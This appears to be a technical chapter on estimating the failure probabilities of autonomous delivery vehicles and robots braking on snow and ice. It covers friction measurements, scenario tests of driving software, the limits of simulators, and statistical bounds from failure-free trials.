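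Ice stood out most from the other surfaces, followed by sand. On ice, the Warthog's median score was 1.6 times its median for grass, gravel and asphalt combined, and the robot drifted sideways at up to 2 m/s. But the scores overlapped so much that no surface differed significantly from the others on this metric alone. The Husky's median turning slip was almost the same on asphalt (0.69 radians per second), grass (0.71) and mud (0.74). For these robots, splitting the data by surface name would have gained little beyond separating out ice.

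How closely the Warthog followed a command depended heavily on the command. On both ice and asphalt, it did best when driving straight at about 1.5 m/s. Turning on the spot gave a score of at least 0.39 on every surface.

Some of the slip on ice was left over from the previous command, because the heavy robot had not settled into its new motion after six seconds. The Warthog's tyre tread also wore down from 12 mm to 2 mm, mostly on asphalt, so the later trials tested a somewhat different vehicle. Each result applies to a particular pairing of robot and surface, and the researchers could not isolate a property of the ground that would carry over to another robot.

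Applying the protocol to braking on snow raises further problems. It assumes that driving over the ground does not change it much, but each pass over deep snow compacts it. The analysis also concentrates on steady motion, whereas a braking vehicle is slowing down. After a command to stop, the metric cannot distinguish a crawl from a full-speed slide. Kᵤ is then zero, and if the correction for direction is ignored (a zero command has no direction), ρ equals 1 for any remaining movement. A delivery team could borrow the random sampling, but it would need to sample starting speeds and brake pressures and record the stopping distance.

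### Measured grip on snow and ice

In February 2026, temperatures fell below −20°C during braking tests at an airfield in Pudasjärvi, Finland. *Improving Winter Braking Safety for Heavy Vehicles* (Siltanen, 2026), a white paper from the tyre maker Nokian, reports friction of 0.107 to 0.112 in five stops on hard polished snow, measured with the company's own tyre sensor. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Braking distances of heavy-duty vehicles tested in winter conditions in Pudasjärvi* (2026) reports that ridges of compacted snow between the tyre tracks became polished during the day and that the slipperiness varied.

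Stopping distances give another estimate of μ, since μ = v²/(2gd) for a stop of length d from speed v. The table applies this formula to Siltanen's distances and to a magazine test, What Car?'s *Snow and ice*. The last column is an average over the whole stop, including any time when the brakes were not using all the grip.

| Vehicle on snow | Stop | Implied μ |
|---|---|---|
| VW Golf on winter tyres (What Car?) | 17.7 m from 25 mph | 0.36 |
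| Passenger car, 1.5 tonnes (Siltanen) | 110 m from 80 km/h | 0.23 |
| Van, 2.2 tonnes (Siltanen) | 170 m from 80 km/h | 0.15 |
| Timber truck and trailer, 76 tonnes (Siltanen) | 207 m from 80 km/h | 0.12 |

In the simple formula, mass cancels out, so Siltanen's three vehicles should have stopped in the same distance. He suggests several reasons why they did not, including brake limits and tyres that grip less well under heavy loads. He also lists greater kinetic energy, but this cannot explain the gap by itself because the friction force also rises with weight. The evidence on load is mixed. Tuutijärvi and colleagues, including Siltanen, measured more braking grip per unit of load as the load rose, though their fast-locking brake may have caused this.

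Siltanen describes how loose snow builds up in a wedge ahead of the tyre and adds to the braking effect of friction. The stopping distance is then v²/[2(μg + a)], where a is the extra deceleration from the wedge. This extra deceleration disappears on hard polished snow, so a vehicle that stops well in fresh snow may need a much longer distance on the same street a day later.

Predicting a vehicle's path is also harder on ice. In *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces*, Turgeon-Roy, Ounally and colleagues (2026) drove a tracked robot with a trailer for 3.4 km on grass (μ of 0.6) and 1.5 km on ice (μ of 0.1). A model that assumed no slip usually predicted the robot's position better on grass, while one that included inertia did better on ice. Errors were about ten times larger on ice, although the ice runs also had more turns and higher speeds.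 The researchers then removed the trailer, which had provided the steering, and turned the robot on ice by swinging a 45 kg weight inside it. They waited for slip to pass 50% before swinging it, because the ice then resisted the turn less.

There is less public evidence about self-driving cars. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed and braking when it detects less traction. Waymo had by then driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, but the post gives no failure rate for any surface. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reported footage from six places and lessons about charging and pick-up points. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (November 2026) still treated robotaxis' performance on snow and ice as an open question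 when Tesla and Waymo were both bringing them to Detroit.

*Testing of AEB in winter conditions* describes more direct trials of automatic emergency braking, run on asphalt and snow at a Swedish proving ground with robots operating the steering and pedals. It concludes that such systems cannot handle low friction. That conclusion may be too broad, because Petin (2025), in *Development of an Adaptive Algorithm for the Automatic Emergency Braking System*, found that a prototype that adapts its braking to the surface avoided collisions significantly better than a version that did not, particularly where friction was low.

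### Stopping within 20 metres

This small competency model for the delivery vehicle uses invented figures. The vehicle is driving on level packed snow when something blocks the road, and it fails if it needs more than 20 metres to stop. It makes an emergency stop using all the available grip, so the numbers differ from those for the earlier stop at a line. For now, we assume the brakes act instantly.

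Setting the stopping distance, v²/(2μg), to 20 metres and taking g as 9.81 m/s² gives the least friction that will do:

μ = v² / (2 × 9.81 × 20) = v² / 392.4

At 10 m/s the vehicle fails if μ is below 0.255. At 7 m/s it fails only if μ is below 0.125.

If the vehicle could measure μ exactly, its failure probability at each speed would be 0 or 1. Suppose it can identify the road only as packed snow, and that μ on packed snow follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold for 10 m/s is then 0.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is 18%. The threshold for 7 m/s is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is 0.023%.

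Efficiency here is the time taken for a 500-metre trip:

| Speed | Trip time | Friction needed | Failure probability per emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 50 s | 0.255 | 0.18 |
| 9 m/s | 56 s | 0.206 | 0.031 |
| 8 m/s | 63 s | 0.163 | 0.0031 |
| 7 m/s | 71 s | 0.125 | 0.00023 |

The weather is the same in every row, but slowing from 10 to 7 m/s cuts the failure probability by a factor of about 800 and adds 21 seconds to the trip. We therefore can't say how competent the vehicle is on packed snow without specifying what it will do there.

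Avoiding each additional failure by slowing down takes more driving time as failures become rarer. If one trip in 1,000 requires an emergency stop, going from 10 to 9 m/s adds about 10 hours of driving for each failure avoided, while going from 8 to 7 m/s adds about 870 hours. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does.

### The tail of the friction distribution

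The figure of 0.00023 is less precise than it looks because it depends on friction values that the team has probably never measured. Only about one stretch of road in 4,300 would be slippery enough to cause a failure at 7 m/s. A team with 100 friction readings would probably have none from such a stretch, so it would be relying on the assumed shape of the curve.

Increasing the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.07 raises the failure probability at 10 m/s from 0.18 to 0.26. At 7 m/s it rises 27-fold, from 0.00023 to 0.0062. The time added by slowing from 8 to 7 m/s falls from about 870 hours per failure avoided to 130, so an error in the standard deviation could also lead the team to choose the wrong speed.

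The mean is also uncertain. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on generating driving video for hazardous weather, uses 0.24 for snow and cites controlled tests that found 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow. With a mean of 0.24 and the original spread, the failure probabilities become 0.62 at 10 m/s and 0.011 at 7 m/s.

A normal curve may also be the wrong shape. Suppose 99% of the road fits the original assumption and the other 1% is polished snow with a μ of 0.11, as at Pudasjärvi. The mean drops only from 0.30 to 0.298 and the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.053, a change that few teams would notice. But every emergency stop from 7 m/s on the polished snow fails, so the overall failure probability at that speed rises to about 0.01, 44 times as high as before. At 10 m/s, the failure probability rises only from 0.18 to 0.19. Looking for polished patches would improve the estimate at 7 m/s far more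 than taking another hundred readings on ordinary snow.

A simulator with one friction value for snow would not show any of this. *VLM-CASE* (2026), for example, uses a driving simulator that has no snow surface, so it adds a snowy texture and sets μ to 0.2. With that value, the formula gives the delivery vehicle a stopping distance of 12.5 metres from 7 m/s and 25.5 metres from 10 m/s every time, so the failure probability would be exactly 0 at 7 m/s and exactly 1 at 10 m/s.

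### Reaction time, slopes and friction sensors

A vehicle moving at v m/s travels vt metres in the t seconds it takes to detect an obstacle and apply its brakes. If this delay is half a second, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s has 15 of the 20 metres left for braking, and one moving at 7 m/s has 16.5 metres. On a downhill slope, part of the vehicle's weight pulls it forwards, so a 5% slope raises the friction coefficient needed by about 0.05 at either speed.

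| Invented example | Failure probability at 10 m/s | Failure probability at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Level road, no delay | 0.18 | 0.00023 |
| Half-second delay | 0.79 | 0.0015 |
| 5% downhill slope | 0.54 | 0.0062 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.024 |

With both, the failure probability at 7 m/s is about 100 times the original figure. A team that tests only on a flat airfield with the brakes ready would miss most of the failures its vehicle will have on a hilly street.

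A vehicle that measures friction while driving could go fast where there is grip and slow down elsewhere, but it is hard to get a good reading without using up the grip. Braking at 1 m/s² without sliding shows only that μ is at least 0.1. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes estimating friction from the highest acceleration reached without slipping. On a one-tenth-scale racing car, the estimates came within 5–10% of force-gauge measurements. But the surfaces were tile and cardboard, and a race car reaches the limit of its grip far more often than a delivery vehicle should.

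*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) presents a method that estimates friction along a route after the drive, using recorded sensor data. The method outperformed common methods that estimate friction during the drive. Connected vehicles could pool these estimates into a shared map, but on snow the map would quickly become outdated as traffic polished the surface.

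An unreliable sensor can be worse than none. Suppose the delivery vehicle drives at 10 m/s when its sensor reads μ above 0.30, and at 7 m/s otherwise. This threshold leaves a margin, because driving at 10 m/s requires a μ of only 0.255. With a perfect sensor and the original assumptions about friction and delay, the failure probability stays at 0.00023 and the average trip time falls from 71 to 61 seconds.

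If the sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the failure probability rises to 0.017, almost entirely because the vehicle sometimes drives at 10 m/s on snow that is more slippery than measured. A vehicle that always drove at 8 m/s, with no sensor, would take less than two seconds longer on average and fail less than a fifth as often.

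## Finding the limits of competency with scenario tests

The failure probabilities for the 20-metre stop came from a formula and an assumed spread of friction. Testers can measure such probabilities directly by staging the same situation many times, changing one difficulty in steps and counting the failures at each step.

Say the delivery vehicle is driving at 8 m/s on packed snow when a foam box drops into its path. The testers change only the distance to the box. They make 20 runs at each distance, each on a different stretch of snow. With the same invented friction as before (a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05) and brakes that act instantly, they could expect these results:

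| Distance to the box | Friction needed | Failure probability | Expected failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.41 | 0.98 | 19.7 |
| 10 m | 0.33 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 12 m | 0.27 | 0.29 | 5.7 |
| 14 m | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 16 m | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| 20 m | 0.16 | 0.0031 | 0.06 |

The failure frequency falls along an S-shaped curve as the distance to the obstacle increases, passing one half at 10.9 metres. Measuring this curve in ordinary driving would take far longer. If one 500-metre trip in 1,000 requires an emergency stop, 120 emergency stops would take 60,000 km of driving on snow, and testers could not choose the obstacle distances.

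A scenario test gives more information than ordinary driving when a situation is rare on the road but easy to stage. It can't show how often the situation arises or include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Testers should also include easy cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

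### Grading cases by the braking they need

Liu and colleagues propose that independent testers examine a vehicle without any knowledge of its software. Their Behavioral Competency Test works like a driving exam. They use "competency" in the industry's pass-or-fail sense, so a vehicle has the competency for a situation if it gets through every test case for that situation without a collision.

In the cut-in test, another car moves into the vehicle's lane. Each case specifies the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. For each case, the researchers calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. They compare it with how hard people brake, using 11,701 cut-ins from a dataset of real traffic.

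| Band for the cut-in test | Braking needed (m/s²) | How human drivers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Below 0.27 | 80% braked harder than 0.27 |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 | 10% braked harder than 1.96 |
| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 | 1% braked harder than 4.41 |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 | |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 | |

The last limit is how hard a vehicle can brake, which on a dry road with a friction coefficient of about 0.72 is at most 0.72 × 9.81 = 7.06 m/s². The testers skip trivial cases, from which they learn little, and infeasible ones, in which no driver could avoid a crash.

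They cannot run every case in between, so they assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. A pass on a harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases, so they place more tests in the high-risk band. They aim for 95% confidence on this basis.

That figure is reliable only if the assumption about neighbours holds. In one case, a car turned right across the path of the vehicle controlled by the software under test. In two of the three runs, which began with 1.26 to 1.28 seconds to a collision, the software braked and avoided it. In the third, which began with 1.25 seconds, the software did not brake, and the vehicle crashed. The software failed this competency anyway, so no false certificate resulted, but the outcome can clearly change abruptly between neighbouring cases.

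### What the software passed and failed

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. They ran each of the 783 cases three times. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies.

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
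|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Following a vehicle | 40 | 0% |
| A vehicle going the same way drifts into the lane | 36 | 0% |
| An oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Another vehicle turns right into the path | 72 | 2.8% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
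| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle joins the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% |

One might expect collisions to become more common from the low-risk band to the high-risk band. In two of the worst situations, they did not rise steadily:

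| Runs with a collision | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle turning left across the path | 39 of 96 (41%) | 51 of 78 (65%) | 75 of 123 (61%) |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 21 of 27 (78%) | 24 of 27 (89%) | 33 of 45 (73%) |

The bands grade cases by how hard a driver who reacts promptly must brake, but Autoware often reacted late or not at all. In 102 of the 165 left-turn collisions, it either started braking at least 1.8 seconds after the other car began to turn or never braked. A late reaction can therefore cause a collision even in a case where gentle braking would have been enough. In some of the high-risk pedestrian cases, Autoware avoided a collision because it had already passed the crossing point when the pedestrian got there. A competency model for this software would need reaction time as a feature, because the required braking explains too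 little of the pattern of collisions.

A system can also pass scenario tests despite near misses or inefficient driving, as Autoware did. It had no collisions when a vehicle drifted into its lane from alongside, but in 31 of the 108 runs its front passed that vehicle's rear. When following another car, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind at cruising speed, while the paper classes 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. In a competency model, the near misses would be a reason to test harder cases, and the long following distance would count as poor efficiency.

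Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on the real track. They used a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road away from a crosswalk, with five cases of each. The Tesla passed all ten. The researchers present this as a demonstration that the method works on a real car. The result can't support much more than that, because a car that failed one such case in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time.

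### From test cases to a crash rate

The share of collisions in the competency test is not a crash rate, because testers chose the mix of cases. A separate Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic and estimates how often it would crash per mile. Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so the simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers more common and then corrects for having done so. Liu and colleagues give each run x the weight

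W(x) = P(x) / q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of the run in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic. If the simulator makes a certain cut-in 100 times as common as it really is, a crash that results from it counts as a hundredth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Autoware's crash rate, estimated from about 3,500 laps of a simulated route, was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about a thousandth as often. The estimate depends on the simulated traffic being realistic. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the types of crash occur about as often as in real life.

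### The same cases on snow

The Autoware tests assumed daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather. If a team reused the cases for the delivery vehicle on snow, the difficulty bands would be wrong. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the hardest possible braking is

0.2 × 9.81 = 1.96 m/s².

By coincidence, this is exactly where the low-risk band for cut-ins ends. Every case in the medium and high bands needs harder braking than that, so cases the vehicle can manage on a dry road become physically impossible to handle on snow unless it can steer away or was already driving more slowly.

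The same boundary of 1.96 m/s² applies when a vehicle drifts into the lane from alongside and in both pedestrian tests. Of the 357 runs in those three situations, 273 (76%) fall in the medium and high bands. When the vehicle joins a roundabout, braking cannot reach part of even the low-risk band, because that band extends to 2.48 m/s².

The grades somewhat overstate the risk because they assume that the vehicle starts each case at its usual speed on an empty road. In the cut-in test, only 2 of the 108 runs needed more than 2 m/s² of braking, although many more were graded medium or high risk. In a real trial on snow, the vehicle would probably fail fewer cases than the bands suggest.

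Recalculating the bands for snow can make software look more competent than it is. Testers leave out infeasible cases because those cases can't distinguish good software from bad. On a slippery road, this removes most of the hard cases, and software that failed them in the dry might pass the rest. The delivery vehicle would then have no recorded failures on snow, even though other cars would still cut in front of it there. The competency model should therefore include infeasible cases with a failure probability near 1, even if nobody tests them. The remedy is usually a change of policy, such as a lower speed, which makes some of them feasible again.

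The ratio of required to available stopping distance, suggested earlier as a feature, also measures how difficult a stop is on any surface. A stop that needs 1.8 m/s² of braking has a ratio of 0.25 on the dry road and 0.92 on the snow.

### Whether to go, and whether it fits

A vehicle should stop when a gap is too narrow, but a test that measures only whether it reached its destination will count that stop as a failure. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, separate the vehicle's decision to try the gap from its ability to get through.

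They build families of scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and vary one measured factor in each family. In one, two parked cars stand on either side of the road, and the gap between them shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The simulated car is 1.84 metres wide. The researchers add room for mirrors and a safety margin, and label any gap under 2.30 metres as blocked. At each width x they estimate two probabilities:

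- commitment, P_go(x), the probability that the driving software attempts the gap
- competence, P_clean(x), the probability that it gets through without touching anything

This "competence" is close to a success probability. One minus competence includes both collisions and runs in which the software doesn't enter the gap, so it isn't a collision probability. Not entering causes an unnecessary delay if the gap is wide enough, but it is the correct decision if the gap is too narrow.

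The boundary on each curve is the width at which the probability is one half. If the results at some width are mixed, the researchers fit a logistic curve,

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*))),

where x* is the boundary and β sets how steeply the curve rises. If every failure lies on one side of every success, they take the midpoint between the last failure and the first success.

The tests covered six learned driving systems and one rule-based "expert", with three runs at each width. Four of the widths were blocked, so each system had 12 blocked runs. The "driving score" in the table is a standard benchmark measure that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

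| Driving software | Mean driving score | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Width at which it attempts half the time | Width at which it gets through cleanly half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 71.5 | 11 | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| SimLingo | 67.8 | 0 | Always attempts | 3.38 m |
| TF++ | 65.6 | 12 | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| TFv6 | 64.3 | 12 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| BridgeDrive | 62.7 | 0 | Always attempts | 2.90 m |
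| Expert | 59.2 | 12 | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |

The average scores of HiP-AD and SimLingo differ by less than four points, yet HiP-AD stopped in 11 of the 12 blocked runs and SimLingo in none. The averages of TFv6 (64.3) and BridgeDrive (62.7) are even closer, but TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs and BridgeDrive in none. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. The seventh system, PlanT 2.0, had the highest average (72.5) and stopped in three runs.

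The score hides this difference because a car that forces its way through gains credit for the rest of the route, which can outweigh the penalty for the collision. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2, while the systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. The credit doesn't always outweigh the penalty, since BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1.

Bulat and colleagues also summarize performance as "decision accuracy", the average of the share of clean passes where passage is possible and the share of stops where it isn't. A system that always stops gets 0.5. Averaged over the parked cars and two tests of turning left through oncoming traffic, the expert got 0.74, TFv6 0.60, HiP-AD 0.44, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. HiP-AD scored poorly because it stopped for parked cars but waited at none of the 29 gaps in oncoming traffic that were too short to use. The expert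 waited at 13 of them.

Even this summary can hide a dangerous change from a developer who looks only at the clean passes. Additional training raised a simulated warehouse robot's average decision accuracy from 0.34 to 0.50, and the robot then got through every passable gap cleanly. But in a set of aisles that the training had not covered, it drove into the obstacles at blocked gaps in all 15 runs, whereas before the training it had waited in all 15.

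### What the 50% point leaves out

Testers look for the boundary at which a vehicle fails about half the time. A vehicle is too unreliable to use there, but the boundary takes few runs to find because even a small number of runs near it produces both successes and failures. Testers can use its location to decide which settings deserve more testing and to tell whether an update has made the vehicle better or worse.

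The distance at which a vehicle fails half the time does not show how often it fails in easier conditions. For example, suppose two invented delivery vehicles both fail half the time when a foam box drops 11 metres ahead. Their failure probabilities follow logistic curves, but vehicle A's curve is twice as steep as vehicle B's (β is 1 per metre for A and 0.5 for B).

| Distance to the box | Vehicle A fails | Vehicle B fails |
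|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 m | 0.047 | 0.18 |
| 20 m | 0.00012 | 0.011 |

At 20 metres, B fails about 90 times as often as A. A needs 17.9 metres to reach one failure in 1,000, and B needs 24.8 metres.

Measuring the slope is of limited help, because the far end of the curve may have a different shape. For example, a logistic curve through the 10-metre and 12-metre results in the first table predicts a failure probability of about 0.0004 at 20 metres, but the value in the table is 0.0031, roughly eight times as high.

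A logistic curve also approaches zero as the task gets easier, so fitting one assumes that the system never fails in easy enough cases. Suppose the delivery vehicle's obstacle detector freezes once in 1,000 stops. This failure doesn't depend on distance and would cause most failures at 30 metres, but it would almost certainly not occur in 20 runs there. In the tests with oncoming traffic, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo similarly collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones, so a single limit describes them badly. On one of these tests, the estimated boundary for TFv6 was 2.87 seconds, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 6.61.

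Supporting a claim about rare failures requires many trials under the conditions where the vehicle will work. The three runs per setting in this study are too few, and the researchers don't suggest otherwise.

### How far to trust a simulator

Nearly all of these results come from simulation. Liu and colleagues name unrealistic sensor data and unrealistic human behaviour as the two main sources of error. They avoided the sensor problem by giving Autoware the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The collisions with pedestrians were therefore failures of prediction, planning or control. The passes are harder to interpret. Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but on a real street it would first have to detect one, perhaps with snow on the camera.

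The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles, and it had crashes like those in the simulation. This is some evidence that the simulated vehicle moves and reacts like the real one. The real car also received exact positions from the computer, so the experiment did not test its sensors.

Simulators also produce failures of their own. Before testing how software responds to roadside objects, Bulat and colleagues checked 23 candidate objects. Seven passed every geometric check but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In one oncoming-traffic setting, the other cars crashed into each other before the tested car arrived. The team excluded these faults, but an unnoticed one could be mistaken for a limit of the vehicle.

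Repeating a simulation doesn't always give the same result. Five runs with the same traffic settings led to two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Repeated runs measure this variation, but they can't correct an error that affects every run, such as a friction value that is too high.

For the delivery vehicle, a team could check the simulator by repeating the tests at a few distances on real snow. If the vehicle fails half the time at 10.9 metres in the simulator and at 14 metres on the track, the simulator underestimates the failure probability, and the team should find out why before using its other results. A match would support the simulator only for that surface and that part of the curve.

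### When difficulties combine

Changing one factor at a time makes the cause of a failure easy to identify, but some failures happen only when two factors change together. In the earlier example of stopping within 20 metres from 7 m/s, a half-second delay on a 5% downhill slope gave a failure probability of 0.024. A team that had tested the delay and the slope separately would have expected 0.0075 by adding the two increases, or 0.040 by multiplying them.

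A carefully measured limit can still depend on conditions that the testers held constant. The minimum safe width of a gap, for example, depends on the obstacles that form it as well as on the software. SimLingo needed a gap of 3.38 metres to get between two parked cars, the widest of any system. When Bulat and colleagues built the gap from a vending machine and street barriers, SimLingo got through at 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any system. HiP-AD was the best of the sensor-based systems between the parked cars but the worst of all systems between the barriers.

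Testing every combination of settings usually takes too many runs. With five factors, six settings of each and 20 runs per setting, changing one factor at a time takes 600 runs, while testing all combinations takes 155,520. Testing the factors in pairs takes 7,200, and a team can reduce that number by starting with the pairs it expects to interact, such as slope and friction, which both affect how much braking is available.

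Random traffic can produce combinations that nobody would put on such a list. In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware sometimes stopped permanently in a small roundabout, but only when another car edged in at a particular position relative to it and Autoware tried to plan a new path. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

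## Estimating failure probability from trials and road miles

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the delivery vehicle makes 300 stops on packed snow and never slides past the line. Its failure probability may still be above zero, even though its observed failure frequency is zero. A vehicle that slides past the line once in 300 stops on average would complete 300 stops without doing so 37% of the time.

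Statisticians therefore work out how high the failure probability could be before such a clean record became surprising. If each stop fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean stops is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a chance below 5% counts as surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Three hundred clean stops support a bound of 0.99%. Failures during the test raise the number of stops needed:

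| Upper bound to support | Stops needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 0.023% | about 13,000 | about 20,600 | about 27,400 |

The second row is the limit of one failure in 1,000 from the earlier test statement. The third row is the braking estimate for an emergency stop from 7 m/s. At the earlier rate of one emergency stop per 1,000 trips of 500 metres, a vehicle would have to cover 6.5 million kilometres of ordinary driving to make 13,000 emergency stops.

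The 95% means that if the failure probability were above the bound, a test of this length would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below the bound.

The team also has to fix the number of stops in advance and count every failure. Suppose the team instead restarts the count whenever the vehicle slides, and reports only the final run of 300 clean stops. A vehicle that slides on average once in 100 stops has a 4.9% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts.

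Good vehicles often fail these tests too. A vehicle that slides once in 2,000 stops has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of making 2,995 stops without sliding. To have a good chance of passing, a team needs a vehicle that slides much less often than the limit allows, or a longer test that permits some failures.

### Starting from a prior

To say how likely it is that the failure probability is below 1%, engineers need a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about the failure probability before the test. A common choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), whose mean is α/(α + β). After r failures in n trials, the updated distribution is

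Beta(α + r, β + n − r),

and its mean is (α + r)/(α + β + n). The two parameters act roughly like failures and successes in trials that the engineers have already seen.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The estimate is then (r + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.33% after 300 clean stops. Other priors give different answers from the same 300 stops:

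| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after 300 clean stops | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.077% | 0.23% |

The last prior is equivalent to about 1,000 trials, so the 300 real trials barely change it. When failures are rare, the choice of prior can affect the estimate more than the test results do.

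A prior with a mean of 50% is cautious for a single condition but works badly for a table with many cells. In the earlier example of a fleet whose table has 1,024 cells and about 98 stops in each, the uniform prior gives a cell with no failures an estimated failure probability of 1%. Averaged over the whole table, the estimate is about 20 times the fleet's actual 0.05%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

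Few engineers can justify a complete prior distribution. An engineer might reasonably say "we are 90% sure that the vehicle meets its design goal", but that isn't enough to choose between Beta(1, 999) and other priors. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use only that statement. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior consistent with it and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

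The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than a goal, ε. The team then wants to claim a looser bound, p. For a clean record, the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. It assumes that a vehicle that meets the goal only just meets it, so that a clean record favours it as little as possible. It also assumes that a vehicle that misses the goal is only just worse than p, so that clean trials are slow to rule it out. The confidence in the claim after n clean trials is then

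θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the delivery team's goal was one failure in 10,000 stops, and it wants 95% confidence that its vehicle fails in at most one stop in 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Clean stops needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The classical bound requires 2,995 stops regardless of the team's prior confidence. A team with good grounds for its confidence can skip most of this testing by including that confidence in the calculation. But if it claims 90% confidence before testing when its evidence justifies only 50%, it will end testing after 830 stops without a failure, when only 68% confidence is justified.

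Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths on the road. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if engineers are already 90% sure that their car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if they are only 10% sure. The researchers suggest that such confidence might come from a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning, because engineers can check it by conventional means.

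No number of failure-free miles will support a claim stricter than the goal, since the assessor has not specified how likely the vehicle is to do better than the goal. The method is also very sensitive to failures. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a record with one death must cover 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the conservative one. After a death, the worst prior changes to one under which a vehicle that meets the goal is nearly perfect, and one death is strong evidence against such a vehicle.

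### Borrowing from similar conditions

Suppose the team has recorded 3,000 clean stops on firm snow but only 50 on snow polished by traffic. The 50 stops alone support a bound of 5.8%. If the team pools all 3,050 stops, the bound falls to 0.1% for both surfaces. Pooling assumes that the vehicle is equally likely to slide on either surface, which is almost certainly false for braking.

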